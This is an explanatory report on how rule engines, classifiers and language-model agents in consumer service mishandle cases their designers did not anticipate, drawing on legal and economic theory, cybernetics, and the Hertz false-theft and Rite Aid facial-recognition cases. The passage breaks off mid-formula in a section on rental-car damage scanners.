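# How automated decision systems in consumer service handle cases their designers did not anticipate

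## What an unanticipated case is and why every service system meets some

Banks, airlines, insurers, retailers and online platforms use software to settle many customer requests. A program approves or refuses a refund, blocks an account, moves a passenger to a later flight or rejects an insurance claim. An automated decision is a decision about a customer that software makes, or that an employee passes on but cannot change.

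Designers of automated decision systems plan for the cases they expect. Customers also bring cases that nobody expected, and the system then produces either no result or one that works against the purpose of the rule it applied. The problem is older than computers. Legal philosophers have written about it for statutes, economists for contracts, and the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby for any system that must stay stable despite disturbances.

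### One request from the customer to outside review

DosSantos DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2026), in *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, put a small retail problem to a group of people. A shirt company accepts returns only if the customer presents the shirt in its original condition. A customer wants to return a shirt that was already torn when it reached her. Of the people who answered, 72.7% would have processed the return, mostly because the damage was not her fault. (The study had 303 participants, but each saw only one of ten versions of a scenario, so the figure probably rests on about thirty answers.)

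Suppose now that the company handles returns by software. The details below are imaginary, though the stages are ordinary ones.

The customer knows that the parcel came crushed, that she opened it the same evening and that a sleeve was ripped. She may still explain this badly, because she doesn't know which details matter. The return form offers her a list of reasons (wrong size, wrong colour, changed my mind) and asks whether the item is in its original condition. She ticks "no", which doesn't record how or when the damage happened. The data record holds an order number, a reason code and the "no". Any explanation she typed sits in a comment field that no rule refers to. The program compares the record with the policy and issues a refusal. The company adopted the policy to stop people from wearing a shirt and then sending it back, but that reason appears in neither the record nor the program.

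When she telephones, the employee hears about the crushed parcel, which was missing from the original decision, but the screen shows "refused: condition" and has no button for any other outcome. When she complains in writing, the complaints team files her letter under "disagrees with returns policy" and checks only whether the program applied the policy correctly, which it did. This doesn't address her objection to the policy itself. An ombudsman or a court could hear her case afresh and order a refund, but that takes months and few people would bother over a shirt. Even then, an order about one shirt would not necessarily change the form.

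### What counts as an unanticipated case

An unanticipated case is one the designers made no provision for, so the system gives either no result or one that defeats the purpose of its own rule. With the torn shirt, the result defeats the rule's purpose because the system refuses someone who never wore the shirt. An example of a case with no result is a bank's online application that requires a first name and a surname. An applicant whose passport shows a single name cannot get past the page.

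Software bugs can produce very similar complaints, but a bug is a failure to carry out a rule that does cover the case. Suppose a shop allows returns for thirty days after delivery, but its program counts from the day of the order. A customer who writes on the twenty-eighth day after delivery is refused, even though the policy allows the return. The programmers can fix this by correcting the code, without changing the policy.

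Designers can anticipate a rare case and overlook a common one. Few passengers die between booking and departure, but an airline may well have a rule that it refunds the fare when the family sends the death certificate. Damaged parcels are far more common, yet the shirt policy doesn't mention them.

Some rules are meant to impose a loss. When a traveller oversleeps and loses a non-refundable fare, the rule has worked as intended, because the airline sold the ticket cheaply on that condition. In practice, an intended loss is the hardest outcome to distinguish from an unanticipated case, because the distinction depends on what the firm was trying to achieve, and often only the firm knows that. A company can claim afterwards that it intended a result nobody had considered, or call a deliberately harsh rule an oversight once a newspaper asks about it.

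Researchers who study workflows, the fixed sequences of steps by which organisations process orders and claims, call an unanticipated case an "exception". DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues cite work from that field which found exceptions outside the original design "surprisingly frequent" in modern business processes. But in consumer service the word usually means a decision to depart from a stated rule in a particular case, and it has that meaning from here on.

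### Why a finite set of rules leaves such cases

The legal philosopher Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, treats a rule as a generalisation that stands in for some deeper reason. Lawmakers who want responsible drivers, for example, set the minimum age at sixteen, knowing that age is only a rough guide to responsibility. A rule is over-inclusive where it covers cases that its reason does not, and under-inclusive where it misses cases that its reason does cover. "No dogs allowed" in a restaurant is over-inclusive because it excludes a well-behaved guide dog, and under-inclusive because it does not exclude bears and pigs. The shirt policy has both faults. It refuses the customer with the ripped sleeve, but accepts a return from the man who wears a shirt to a wedding with the tags tucked inside and sends it back clean.

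Lawmakers can see in advance that a minimum driving age is only a rough fit. Schauer adds that even a rule that seems to fit perfectly may misfire in a circumstance "neither imagined nor imaginable" when it was written. He does not conclude that such rules are defective. In a review of his work, DeCew writes that the misfit raises the question of whether to keep the rule or revise it.

How much harm the misfit does depends on how the decision-maker treats the rule. A person can act on the reason behind the rule, or can apply its terms even where they give the wrong answer. Schauer calls only the second rule-based decision-making. He thinks American law is somewhere between the two, because judges follow the recognised rule but take a quick "peek" at everything else, and depart from the rule when they notice something glaring. He considers the objection that nobody can know that nothing outweighs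 the rule without first examining the things that might, and tentatively answers that a person can be open to surprises without looking for them. An employee listening to the story of the torn shirt does this without effort, but for conventional software, somebody has to decide beforehand what will count as glaring and write that down as another rule.

Trouble also arises when it is unclear whether a rule's words cover a case. H.L.A. Hart (1961), in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law*, discussed a rule that bans vehicles from a park. A motor-car is plainly a vehicle, but with a bicycle, roller skates or a child's electric toy car there are reasons on both sides, and no convention settles the matter. Hart called this feature of general language open texture. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) describes it as a core of clear applications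 surrounded by a penumbra of uncertainty. The American legal theorist Lon Fuller went further. In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* (1958), a reply to an earlier lecture in which Hart had used the same example, he argued that the wording of a rule can never determine an outcome by itself. Even on Hart's narrower view, the shirt policy is unclear. "Original condition" may mean the state in which the shirt left the factory or the state in which the customer received it. On the second reading, the torn shirt qualifies.

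Better drafting reduces the number of unanticipated cases, but H.L.A. Hart gives two reasons why it cannot eliminate them. Rule-makers do not know every combination of facts the future will bring, and so their own aims are partly unformed. The makers of the park rule decided that quiet matters more than motor-cars, but they never decided whether it matters more than children with electric toys, because the question had not come up. When it does, someone has to make that choice, and more information about the toy car will not settle it. Rule-makers can avoid this by fixing the meaning of their terms when they write the rule, but they then settle future cases "in advance, but also in the dark", without knowing what those cases will involve.

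Hart also wrote that complete rules would be possible in a world with a finite number of features, if its lawmakers knew every way those features could combine. A customer database roughly fits this description. Each record has a limited set of fields and permitted values, so a careful programmer can write a rule for every combination. The rules may then cover every possible record but still miss some customers' situations, because the database has no field for the crushed parcel.

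Return terms are also part of a contract, and economists have their own explanation for why contracts have gaps. In *Transaction Cost Economics*, his Nobel lecture, Oliver Williamson (2009) starts from bounded rationality, Herbert Simon's term for the idea that people try to act rationally but can do so only within limits. He argues that all complex contracts are therefore incomplete. In *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation*, the economists John Moore and Oliver Hart (1988) add that the parties may be unable to describe a circumstance precisely enough for a court to verify later that it occurred. Whether the sleeve ripped in the van or in the customer's hallway is one such circumstance. A company that foresaw torn deliveries might still leave them out of its policy because it could not check the claim.

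In *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, Oliver Hart (2017) writes that the critical question is who decides about something missing from a contract. His example is a power plant built beside a coal mine. The two firms sign a long contract for coal of a certain purity, but they can't list every impurity that might one day matter. Ten years later, ash turns out to matter. The mine may be within its rights to deliver coal with a high ash content, and it can charge the plant a high price for anything better, so the decision belongs to whoever owns the mine. Something similar holds at the returns desk in consumer service. The company wrote the terms and runs the program, so it gets its way on whatever the terms leave out until someone makes it do otherwise.

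Hart and Moore (1999), in *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts*, acknowledge that the theory had been criticized almost from the start for lacking rigorous foundations, and offer a model to supply them. That criticism concerns how to derive incompleteness formally. It does not dispute that actual contracts are ambiguous and omit important things, which lawyers knew long before economists modelled it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, apply the same observation to software. They argue that the goal designers specify for an artificial agent differs from what the people concerned actually value, much as a contract differs from what its parties wanted. The coal example also has a practical lesson. The power plant's owners cannot foresee ash, but they can foresee that something unexpected will happen, and they can buy the mine or build elsewhere.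 Similarly, the designers of a returns system cannot list the cases they have not thought of, but they can decide in advance who will deal with them.

Ashby's account makes no mention of language or bargaining. Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, describes a game on a table of letters. One player, the disturbance, picks a row. The other, the regulator, sees that choice and picks a column, and the letter where row and column meet is the outcome. Suppose that no letter appears twice in the same column, so that the regulator must answer each new disturbance with a new move if it wants the same outcome. With nine rows and three columns, even the best play leaves at least three different outcomes, nine divided by three. Ashby measures variety as the logarithm of the number of possibilities, which turns the division into a subtraction:

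variety of outcomes ≥ variety of disturbances − variety of responses

This is the law of requisite variety. In a returns system, the rows are the things that can go wrong with a parcel and the columns are the responses available to the program. If many things can go wrong and the program can only refund or refuse, some customers will get the wrong response. Ashby adds that a regulator's capacity as a channel of communication limits how much it can regulate. A form with a single yes/no box can distinguish only two kinds of case, however many remedies the company has available.

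The law is a theorem about tables, and it applies only as far as the table resembles the service. One of Ashby's exercises shows how a small repertoire can suffice. A butler has only whisky, gin and sherry, and expects one of three guests but does not know which. Two of them drink sherry and the third drinks gin, so he can serve whoever comes. Similarly, a no-questions-asked refund suits a torn shirt, a late parcel or an item in the wrong colour. The entry *The Law of Requisite Variety* on the Principia Cybernetica website makes a stronger objection with the example of a bacterium that finds food and avoids poison with only two actions, speeding up or slowing down its random movements. Simple services can therefore avoid many unanticipated cases by offering the same generous remedy for different problems. An insurer or a bank has less room to do this because more is at stake in each decision.

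### What fixed rules do well

Fixed rules still have considerable advantages. Once written, a rule costs almost nothing to apply to another customer, while each extra rule for an odd case costs money to write and maintain. Customers can also read a fixed rule before they buy. H.L.A. Hart considers this a basic need of any legal system, because people must be able to apply most rules to themselves without asking an official.

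Fixed rules also treat like cases alike, and the shirt experiment shows how inconsistent unaided judgment can be. More than a quarter of the people asked would not have processed the return. In another scenario, only 59.6% approved a delivery to an address 0.01 miles outside the permitted radius. Customers can also fairly complain if their refunds depend on who answers the phone. Some people also lie. Anyone can say that a shirt arrived torn, and a company that pays refunds on the claim alone should expect more such claims. An employee who can waive a fee may do so for friends or for customers who shout.

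Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, finds the same tension in public agencies, among the judges, police officers and social workers whom political scientists call street-level bureaucrats. Rules make decisions consistent and predictable, while discretion, the authority to choose among outcomes by judging the particular case, adds flexibility but also allows bias. Green reports no objective way to decide how much of each an agency should have.

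Schauer thinks people often overstate the argument from predictability, and he defends rules partly by comparing how many mistakes different procedures make. Following a rule produces some silly results, but so does letting people depart from it whenever it looks silly to them, because they sometimes misjudge. If one procedure makes six mistakes in a thousand decisions and another makes ten, he sees nothing immoral in choosing the one that makes six, even though its mistakes are obvious and someone could have corrected each one. The comparison should also include how much harm each mistake does. The argument is sound as far as it goes, but it needs figures for both kinds of error, and a company may find one kind easier to count. Money paid to a fraudster appears in the accounts, but a customer wrongly refused may shop elsewhere without the company learning of its mistake.

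The rest of Schauer's defence concerns power. When one person makes a rule and another applies it, the rule keeps the second person from taking over the first person's job. He was writing about judges, police officers and legislatures, but the same division exists in any large firm. An employee who rewrites the returns policy for one caller is doing work that the company gave to someone else. Schauer argues that who should have the power to revise rules depends on the institution. He does not claim that rules are always good to have, or that only the people who wrote them should revise them. In the shirt company, that power belongs to whoever owns the returns policy, and that person has not yet heard about the sleeve.

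### Three kinds of system

How a service fails on such a case depends on the software that handles it. A rule engine applies explicit if-then rules to the fields of a customer record, as the imaginary returns program does. A classifier, which is a model trained on past cases, gives a new case a score or a label, such as the probability that a card payment is fraudulent. A language-model agent is a large language model that talks with the customer, reads the written policy and acts through software tools, for example to issue a refund.

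Green wrote in 2022 that algorithms follow predetermined decision rules and cannot adapt to novel or marginal circumstances. That describes a rule engine very well but an agent less well, because an agent can take in the customer's own account of the crushed parcel and so at least receives the facts that the form left out.

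## How rule engines fail when no rule fits

A rule engine handles a case in four steps. A person or another program fills in the fields of the customer's record, the engine checks those fields against its conditions, the results determine which branch it follows, and that branch triggers an action, often in several other systems. A case that no rule fits can go wrong at any of these steps, and the remaining steps usually still run as designed.

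### A passenger who travelled by coach

In an invented example, an airline cancels the return flight of any passenger recorded as a no-show on the outward flight. The rule lets the airline resell a seat that would probably fly empty, and stops people from buying a discounted return ticket and using only the half they want. One Friday the airline has to use a smaller aircraft than planned. Twelve passengers no longer fit, so the airline hires a coach, which brings them to the same city four hours late. One of the twelve has a return flight on Sunday evening.

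The status field for her outward flight accepts four values: flown, moved to another flight, cancelled by the passenger, and no-show. The gate agent has the coach passengers' names on a sheet of paper, but the system will not close the flight until everyone has a status. "Moved to another flight" needs a flight number, which a coach does not have. "Flown" would make the passenger count higher than the number of people on the aircraft, and "cancelled by the passenger" would charge her a fee. The agent chooses "no-show", which is true in the narrow sense that she did not board that aircraft.

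Staff who know a program well sometimes get around a forced choice by entering something false. *Exceptions and Exception Handling in Computerized Information Processes* (Strong and Miller, 1995) mentions engineers who learned to enter "incorrect" parameters to get correct results. The gate agent could have done the same by entering "flown", but only if they knew what the program would later do with the entry.

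The engine tests its conditions an hour after departure. The outward status is "no-show" and the ticket includes a return flight, so the rule applies unless the passenger qualifies for an exemption. The designers wrote two exemptions, one for people whose connecting flight on the same airline arrived late and one for people who telephoned before departure. Both depend on fields that are empty in her record. An empty field can mean that something did not happen or that nobody recorded it, and the engine treats the two alike.

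When no exemption is left to test, the engine takes the default branch, which handles all remaining cases. Without a default it would stop without a result, like the bank form that could not accept a customer with only one name. This airline's default is to cancel the return booking. Its designers were probably thinking of people who overslept or never meant to fly, but the default also applies to every situation they did not anticipate. They could have made the engine keep the booking or send the remaining cases to an employee. Keeping the booking would have left some seats empty on Sunday evenings. By choosing the default, the designers decided whether the airline or the passenger would bear the loss in cases they had overlooked.

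Other systems then act on the cancellation. The seat goes back on sale, and by Saturday another customer has bought it. The accounts system records the unused fare as income, and the trip disappears from the passenger's phone. None of these systems receives the reason for the cancellation or checks it again. The passenger finds out at the airport on Sunday. One employee could have corrected the mistake in a minute on Friday, but someone else now holds her seat, so the airline has to find her another flight.

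### The cost of one more rule

The airline could add a fifth status, "moved to ground transport", and exempt those passengers. Perhaps nobody thought of it, or someone did and decided it was not worth the money.

The legal scholar Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, gives an economic account of the choice between rules and standards. He defines a rule as having its content set before people act, and a standard as having its content set afterwards. "Cancel the return flight of every passenger with the status no-show" is a rule. "Cancel the return flight of anyone who has abandoned the journey" would be a standard, because someone would have to decide later whether taking a coach counts as abandoning it. A rule takes more work to write, but a standard takes more work each time someone applies it, so settling a question in advance is most worthwhile when the question comes up often.

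Kaplow treats the amount of detail as separate from the choice between a rule and a standard. A rule can be crude or can list thirty exemptions. The airline's rule is over-inclusive, but the airline could spare the coach passenger by paying for a more detailed rule instead of replacing it with a standard.

Suppose that one more rule costs $5,000 a year to keep, because programmers must test it whenever the booking system changes and gate staff must learn the new status. The case arises 20 times a year. Each wrong cancellation costs the airline $50 in staff time and goodwill payments, and costs the passenger $600 for a new ticket and a hotel. The rule would save the airline 20 × $50 = $1,000 a year, much less than it costs, so the airline leaves it unwritten. Its passengers lose 20 × $600 = $12,000. For a case that arises *n* times a year, the two tests are:

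the rule pays for the airline if 50 × *n* > 5,000, so if *n* is above 100

the rule pays for airline and passengers together if 650 × *n* > 5,000, so if *n* is 8 or more

Cases whose frequency falls between those two numbers are common enough to justify a rule but too rare for the airline to want one. Making the airline bear more of the loss would narrow that range. At 20 cases a year, the rule saves the airline money once each mistake costs it more than $250.

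This calculation leaves out factors that affect the result. If the passenger buys her new ticket from the same airline, part of her $600 is the airline's income, so the combined loss is smaller and the airline has even less reason to write the rule. Damage to its reputation gives the airline more reason to write it, but only if the airline can measure that damage. Finding *n* is a harder problem, because the database lists all twelve coach passengers as no-shows. An analyst who searched it for passengers moved to coaches would find none.

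An employee could also judge each case as it arises, which amounts to using a standard. At $25 a case, judging twenty would cost $500, less than the airline now loses on them. But someone would first have to find the twenty coach passengers among the no-shows. If the airline has 10,000 no-shows a year and a quick look at each costs $1, finding them costs $10,000, twenty times as much as judging them.

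### Who repairs what the rules miss

Strong and Miller studied a large manufacturer of electronic systems, which funded the research and asked to remain anonymous. Its software handled about 100,000 orders a year, assigning each component to a factory and setting a month for shipment. One hundred employees, called order processors, then checked the results.

The company had intended people to intervene only occasionally, but every order needed some manual work, in large part because the program chose only the month of production and a person always had to choose the week. The factory assignments are better evidence that the rules no longer fitted, because people had to correct them in roughly a quarter to a half of orders. The program had been accurate when the company installed it, but the company had since opened some plants and merged others, and the programmers had not yet rebuilt the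 program to match. Order processors therefore read every line of every order. Even after their checks, 8% of orders, or about 8,000 a year, still had a fault that someone discovered later in the factory or on the customer's premises.

These numbers come from one manufacturer in the early 1990s and include missing addresses and typing mistakes as well as cases without a rule, so they do not give a failure rate for banks or airlines. Strong and Miller relied on six informants, eight days of observation and records of about 1,000 orders. Their study is more useful for showing how a company can run on rules that do not fit without this being obvious. The order processors could overwrite a wrong factory assignment, so most customers never saw one. These corrections also made fixing the program less urgent, and temporary remedies tended to become permanent. The people who maintained the program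 did not always hear about the faults.

Managers also tried to prevent awkward cases by building official policy into the software. Sales contracts barred customers from changing an order within 30 days of delivery. Customers changed their orders anyway, and the company could not stop them because they could refuse to accept the goods. The software still enforced the ban, so employees had to resubmit some revised orders as if they were new. Strong and Miller found that such controls made departures from policy more expensive but did not remove the need for them. An airline passenger has much less leverage than a company buying costly machinery because she has already paid and has no goods to refuse.

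Strong and Miller argue that some cases are so rare or complicated that having a person handle them costs less than writing and maintaining rules for them. One of the company's programs assigned factories for large products and covered only 80% of orders, although company policy required 95%. Management was unhappy, but the developers and order processors seemed content to leave the rest to people. Another program, which worked out how components fitted together, handled 98% of its orders and reported to technicians why it could not complete the others. This worked because the program could detect that it had failed. The airline's engine cannot detect its failure in the coach passenger's case, because it reaches a result without difficulty.

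Software engineers have also tried to write repairs into the program as handlers, which are procedures that run when a specified kind of trouble occurs. *Workflow Exception Patterns* (Russell, van der Aalst and ter Hofstede, 2006) identifies five kinds of trouble in workflow systems: a task fails, a deadline passes, a necessary person or piece of data is unavailable, a signal arrives from outside, or the process breaks a constraint. A designer then has 15 options for the task itself, 3 for the other tasks under way and 3 for recovery, which makes 135 combinations, though not all of them suit every kind of trouble.

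In one example, a warehouse system reassigns the job if an employee misses the deadline for collecting the items in an order. It also checks whether the order can leave within 48 hours and, if not, credits the customer's account. The customer gets a sensible remedy without having to complain, because a designer expected warehouses to be late sometimes.

Russell and colleagues state explicitly that designers can write handlers only for types of trouble they expect. Their scheme also assumes that the system can detect the trouble immediately. The coach passenger's case fits none of their five types. Every task finished on time, the data were available and no constraint was broken. The airline could add a constraint that nobody on a list of coach passengers may have the status "no-show", but only a designer who had already thought of her case would write it.

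Their recovery options also explain why her problem was harder to fix on Sunday than on Friday. A rollback undoes the effects of what went wrong, and compensation makes up for effects that remain. The airline could have rolled back the cancellation before it resold the seat. After that, it could only compensate her with another flight or money.

The software of the time gave designers little help even with problems they expected. Russell and colleagues examined eight workflow products and process languages and found widespread support only for handling missed deadlines. None of the eight could handle an unavailable person or piece of data. The study covers products from about twenty years ago, but designers using newer tools would still have to specify problems in advance.

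### The Hertz theft reports

Over several years, the car-rental company Hertz reported customers to the police for stealing cars they had rented. In December 2022 it announced that it would pay $168 million to settle 364 people's claims, according to WYSU's *Hertz will pay $168 million to customers it falsely accused of stealing* (2022), an NPR story. Some had spent months in jail. The case shows what can happen when a company acts on its records without checking them against the customer's situation. It is not a pure example of a rule engine, because public documents do not establish how much of the process was software and how much was staff following procedure.

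The most detailed account comes from a court motion by people suing Hertz, the Group 4 False Police Report Claimants (2021). They said that when a customer extended a rental, Hertz placed a temporary hold on the customer's card to check that the account was valid and had enough money in it. A hold can fail because the balance is low the week before payday, even if the customer can pay the full bill later. The claimants alleged that when a hold failed, Hertz deleted the extension without telling the customer and moved the due date back to before the extension began, so someone who had permission to keep the car appeared in the records as weeks overdue.

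According to the motion, Hertz used those records to compile a "theft package" for the police. The package presented the customer as not having paid, although Hertz charged the full amount at about the time it filed the report. The claimants said that Hertz did not tell the police about the payment, and they cited an internal policy, W7-02, as the source of this practice. If they are right, Hertz treated a failed hold as theft, much as a "no-show" was treated as an abandoned journey.

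Other records were wrong for different reasons. A woman who rented a car one way from Florida to Texas in 2007 said an employee told her Hertz had reported it stolen because she had not returned it to Florida. In April 2020, police arrested a man at gunpoint although his rental ran until late July, and released him after Hertz confirmed the dates. WYSU also reported that Hertz sometimes linked a stolen car to the wrong customer.

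Not all of these cases were unanticipated. Forgetting to record an extension is an ordinary employee mistake, and if Hertz deleted extensions under a written policy, someone had anticipated the situation and chosen a bad response. The one-way rental is closer to an unanticipated case, if the procedure for overdue cars involved checking only the location where the rental began. Because Hertz settled, no court tested most of the claimants' account.

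Hertz maintained that it involved the police only as a last resort. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2022), the company said it tried calls, texts, emails and certified letters, and worked for about 63 days past the return date to recover a car privately. But if Hertz had changed the return date to an earlier one, some of those days fell within an extension that the customer believed to be valid.

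The number of false reports is unknown. Hertz said it reported 0.014% of its 25 million rentals a year as stolen, or about 3,500. Bloomberg News' *Hertz Accuses Thousands of Car Renters of Theft, Court Papers Show* (2022) recounts that the claimants cited internal data showing nearly 8,000 reports a year over one four-year period. Both figures include real thefts. Even the higher figure is a tiny share of rentals, so a company that judged its procedure by the percentage of customers affected would have seen little wrong. The settlement averages about $460,000 a person, and Hertz incurred most of that cost years after the arrests.

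Hertz and the claimants' lawyers disagree about why theft reports stayed in force after the facts had changed. According to WYSU, Hertz rented out some cars again without rescinding the earlier report, so police stopped the next driver. Entrepreneur reported that Hertz's chief executive, Stephen Scherr, said the company had withdrawn reports when it found the cars, but that the "rescission wasn't recognized". The claimants' lawyers alleged that Hertz did not correct reports because doing so would damage its credibility with the police, according to *230 Hertz Customers Allege False Arrest Over Rentals Reported Stolen*, an article on the car site Motor1.

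When one customer asked for help in 2021, Hertz replied by email that it was "not empowered to dismiss" the police report and that he must go through the courts. Hertz was partly right, since prosecutors decide whether to drop a charge, but it could still give them the facts they needed. The Group 4 False Police Report Claimants describe a Colorado man whom police arrested at an airport in August 2021, although he had never rented from Hertz. Hertz checked and told prosecutors that he was not the renter, and they dropped the charges the day after his arrest.

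In October 2025, Hertz's lawyer told the Delaware Supreme Court that the false arrests all stemmed from the company's theft-prevention policy and practices, according to Bloomberg Law's *Hertz Spars With Insurers on $168 Million Theft-Prevention Deal* (2025). Hertz was trying to make its insurers pay for the settlement by having the arrests treated as a single event. Lower courts had already sided with the insurers.

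## How classifiers misjudge customers unlike those they were trained on

The passenger who travelled by coach lost her flight because no exemption matched her record and the engine took its default branch. A classifier doesn't need a default branch because its formula turns any complete record into a score. A customer the designers overlooked therefore still gets a score, with nothing to distinguish it from other customers' scores.

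### How a record becomes a blocked account

Suppose a bank wants to find "mule" accounts, which criminals use to receive stolen money and pass it on. The bank collects old accounts that its investigators have labelled honest or criminal, and a training program fits a formula that separates the two groups. A real model might use hundreds of fields. This invented one uses only *n*, the number of people who paid into the account for the first time in the past two days, and *w*, the share of their money that the customer has already withdrawn:

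*z* = −6 + 0.2*n* + 3*w*

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

The second line converts *z* into a number between 0 and 1, which the bank reads as the probability that the account is criminal. A customer with two new payers who has withdrawn a fifth of the money has a *z* of −5 and a score of 0.7%.

Then a man's house burns down, and over a weekend forty people who have never paid him before send him money. He withdraws 90% of it in cash for clothes and a rented room. His *z* is −6 + 8 + 2.7 = 4.7, which gives a score of 99%. The score has no effect until the bank chooses a threshold for blocking accounts. If the threshold is 90%, the program freezes his account on Monday morning.

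The training data may have contained no collection for a fire victim, but the formula still adds 0.2 for each new payer. His score is extreme because his record is far from the ordinary ones, and the bank has the least evidence about such records. A score of 99% does not mean that the bank has checked a hundred such collections and found ninety-nine to be criminal. Classifiers that use other formulas also score every record unless their designers add a separate check for unfamiliar ones. *Street-Level Algorithms* (Alkhatib and Bernstein, 2019) gives the example of a content filter that encounters a new slur and probably misjudges it with high confidence.

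### When customers change and the model does not

Before using the model, the bank tests it on old accounts held out of the training data. The result is a good guide to the model's accuracy only while new customers resemble the old ones. Distribution shift is a change in the mix of cases between training and use. This could happen if the bank expanded into another country, or if a new payment app made it common for forty friends to share the cost of a present.

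Words that a classifier learned from one kind of case can also appear in a different kind. YouTube uses a classifier to decide which videos are suitable for advertising, and Alkhatib and Bernstein describe how it labelled videos by transgender creators as sexually explicit, which cost them their advertising income. When creators removed "transgender" from a title and changed nothing else, the same videos earned money again, which shows that the word affected the result. They suggest, though they did not examine the data, that the model's training data came from a time when fewer transgender people talked publicly about their lives.

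More training data would help with changes that affect many customers, but much less with rare combinations of circumstances. Alkhatib and Bernstein point out that a dataset ten or even a hundred times larger may contain only one more example of such a combination.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Even when customers resemble those it was trained on, a classifier that looks accurate can be wrong about most of the people it flags. Suppose a bank has 1,000,000 customers, of whom 1,000 are fraudsters. Its model catches 90% of the fraudsters and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It therefore flags 900 fraudsters and 9,990 honest customers (false positives), so about 8% of its 10,890 flags are correct. The false positives outnumber the fraudsters it catches because the bank has 999 honest customers for every fraudster.

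Moving the threshold reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other. The middle row below is the example just given, and the other two rows show what a lower and a higher threshold might do.

| Threshold | Fraudsters flagged | Honest customers flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 950 | 29,970 | 3% |
| Middle | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| Higher | 600 | 999 | 38% |

The best threshold depends on what each mistake costs. If *p* is the probability of fraud, *L* the loss from leaving a fraudster's account open and *C* the cost of blocking an honest customer, then blocking pays when *p* × *L* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*, which means:

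*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

Suppose a fraudster costs the bank $500 and a wrongful block costs it $20 in staff time. The bank should then block any account whose probability of fraud is above 3.8%. If the wrongful block also costs the customer $200 in late fees and missed payments, counting that loss raises the threshold to 31%. In the earlier airline example, most of the loss also fell on the customer, which is why the airline left its rule unwritten. But neither threshold would help the man whose house burned down, because the calculation assumes that the score is a true probability of fraud, and his score is not.

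The false positive rate can also be much higher for one group than for customers overall. Suppose 5,000 of the honest customers recently arrived from abroad and the model flags 40% of them because their records are short. They account for 2,000 of the 9,990 false positives, although they are only 0.5% of honest customers. The bank's overall false positive rate is still 1%. If the new arrivals also include five fraudsters and the model catches all five, about one in 400 flags in that group is correct.

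### Rite Aid's match alerts

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, brought a case against the drugstore chain Rite Aid over its use of facial recognition to keep suspected shoplifters out of its stores. In its complaint, the FTC (2023) describes software that compared shoppers' faces with a database of at least tens of thousands of people and gave each possible match a confidence score. If the score passed a threshold that Rite Aid had chosen with its suppliers, employees received an alert on their phones. The alert showed both pictures and an instruction, usually to ask the person to leave and call the police if they refused. It generally did not show the score, so employees could not tell a borderline match from a strong one.

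Comparing each face with so many others multiplies a small error rate. If a database holds 20,000 images and each comparison has a one-in-a-million chance of a false match, about 2% of innocent shoppers will set off an alert. The real error rate is unknown, but details in the complaint suggest it was high. Many of the stored images were blurred or badly lit, or showed faces turned away from the camera, although a supplier had told Rite Aid that only good-quality images were useful. In five days, one image produced over 900 alerts in more than 130 stores across the country. Employees in the Bronx uploaded another image in May 2020, and by July it had produced over 1,000 alerts, 99% of them in the Los Angeles area, according to the FTC.

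The system once matched a Black woman to a picture that employees described as "a white lady with blonde hair". They called the police and asked her to leave before they noticed the mistake. The FTC also alleges that alerts with low scores were more common in stores in areas where Black or Asian residents were the largest group than in mainly White areas, and that these alerts were more often wrong.

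Rite Aid seems to have made little provision for wrong matches, an obvious risk of facial recognition. An internal presentation in favour of expanding the system listed only one risk, "media attention and customer acceptance". Rite Aid settled the case and accepted a five-year ban on using the technology for surveillance, so no court tested the allegations. In a statement that VentureBeat reported, the company said it had piloted the system in a limited number of stores and had stopped using it before the FTC began to investigate.

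The FTC could not give an overall error rate because Rite Aid had not tracked one. Company policy required employees to record the outcome of every alert, but between December 2019 and July 2020 they recorded no outcome for about two thirds of alerts. For the Bronx image, they recorded outcomes for fewer than 3% of alerts. They marked all of those as bad matches, but the image stayed in the database.

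### Mistakes that leave no evidence

Rite Aid could have learned more by making its employees fill in the form. In other services, there may be no outcome to record. A lender that refuses a loan never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid it, so when it retrains its model, it has results only for the people it accepted. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because earlier decisions select which cases have a known outcome.

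The gap affects only mistaken refusals. If a borrower defaults, the default appears in the next set of training data and the model can be corrected, but an applicant who was wrongly refused leaves no record of repayment, so the model will probably refuse the next person like her. The results can be worse if a bank treats every blocked account as a confirmed fraud. The data then labels the man whose house burned down as a criminal, which makes the next collection for a fire victim look more suspicious.

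A lender can find some of its classifier's mistakes by lending to a small random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse and seeing how many repay, though it loses money on those who don't. A bank can hardly run the same experiment with suspected money launderers, but it could have investigators examine a random sample of blocked accounts.

According to *Information on annual financial crime data return* (2026), a reply from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority to an information request, firms ended 453,230 customer relationships for financial-crime reasons in 2024/25. The figure for 2016/17 was 45,091, about a tenth as many. Neither figure separates closures by software from closures by staff, or correct decisions from mistaken ones.

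GB News' *Debanking skyrockets to record high as nearly 500,000 accounts shut down* quotes two opposing responses to the latest figure. UK Finance, which represents the banks, said they close accounts "only after extensive review and investigation", while James Graham of the Prosperity Institute, a think tank, said nobody believes that another 453,000 people are financial criminals. Graham may be right, but banks act on suspicion and do not need to show that a customer committed a crime. Once a bank closes an account, it also can no longer see what the customer does next, so it has no outcome to check its suspicion against.

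The number of closures for all reasons is harder to find because the FCA does not routinely collect it. As a rough guide, an earlier FCA review found that firms in the middle of the range closed between 0.2% and 3.4% of personal accounts in the year to June 2023 (Mortgage Solutions, 2023). Many of those accounts were dormant.

### Rental-car damage scanners

Scanners that inspect rental cars leave better evidence because they photograph each car at pickup and again at return. Software compares the photos and flags any difference as new damage. The Star's *AI is making sure you pay for that ding* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times article, describes how Hertz used scanners made by UVeye at six US airports. The system automatically sent the customer a damage report, and an employee reviewed it only if the customer objected.

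Old damage looks new if the scanner misses it at collection and detects it on return. If the scanner detects a scratch with probability *d* on each pass, and the two passes are independent, the chance of a false charge is:

(1 − *d*) × *d*

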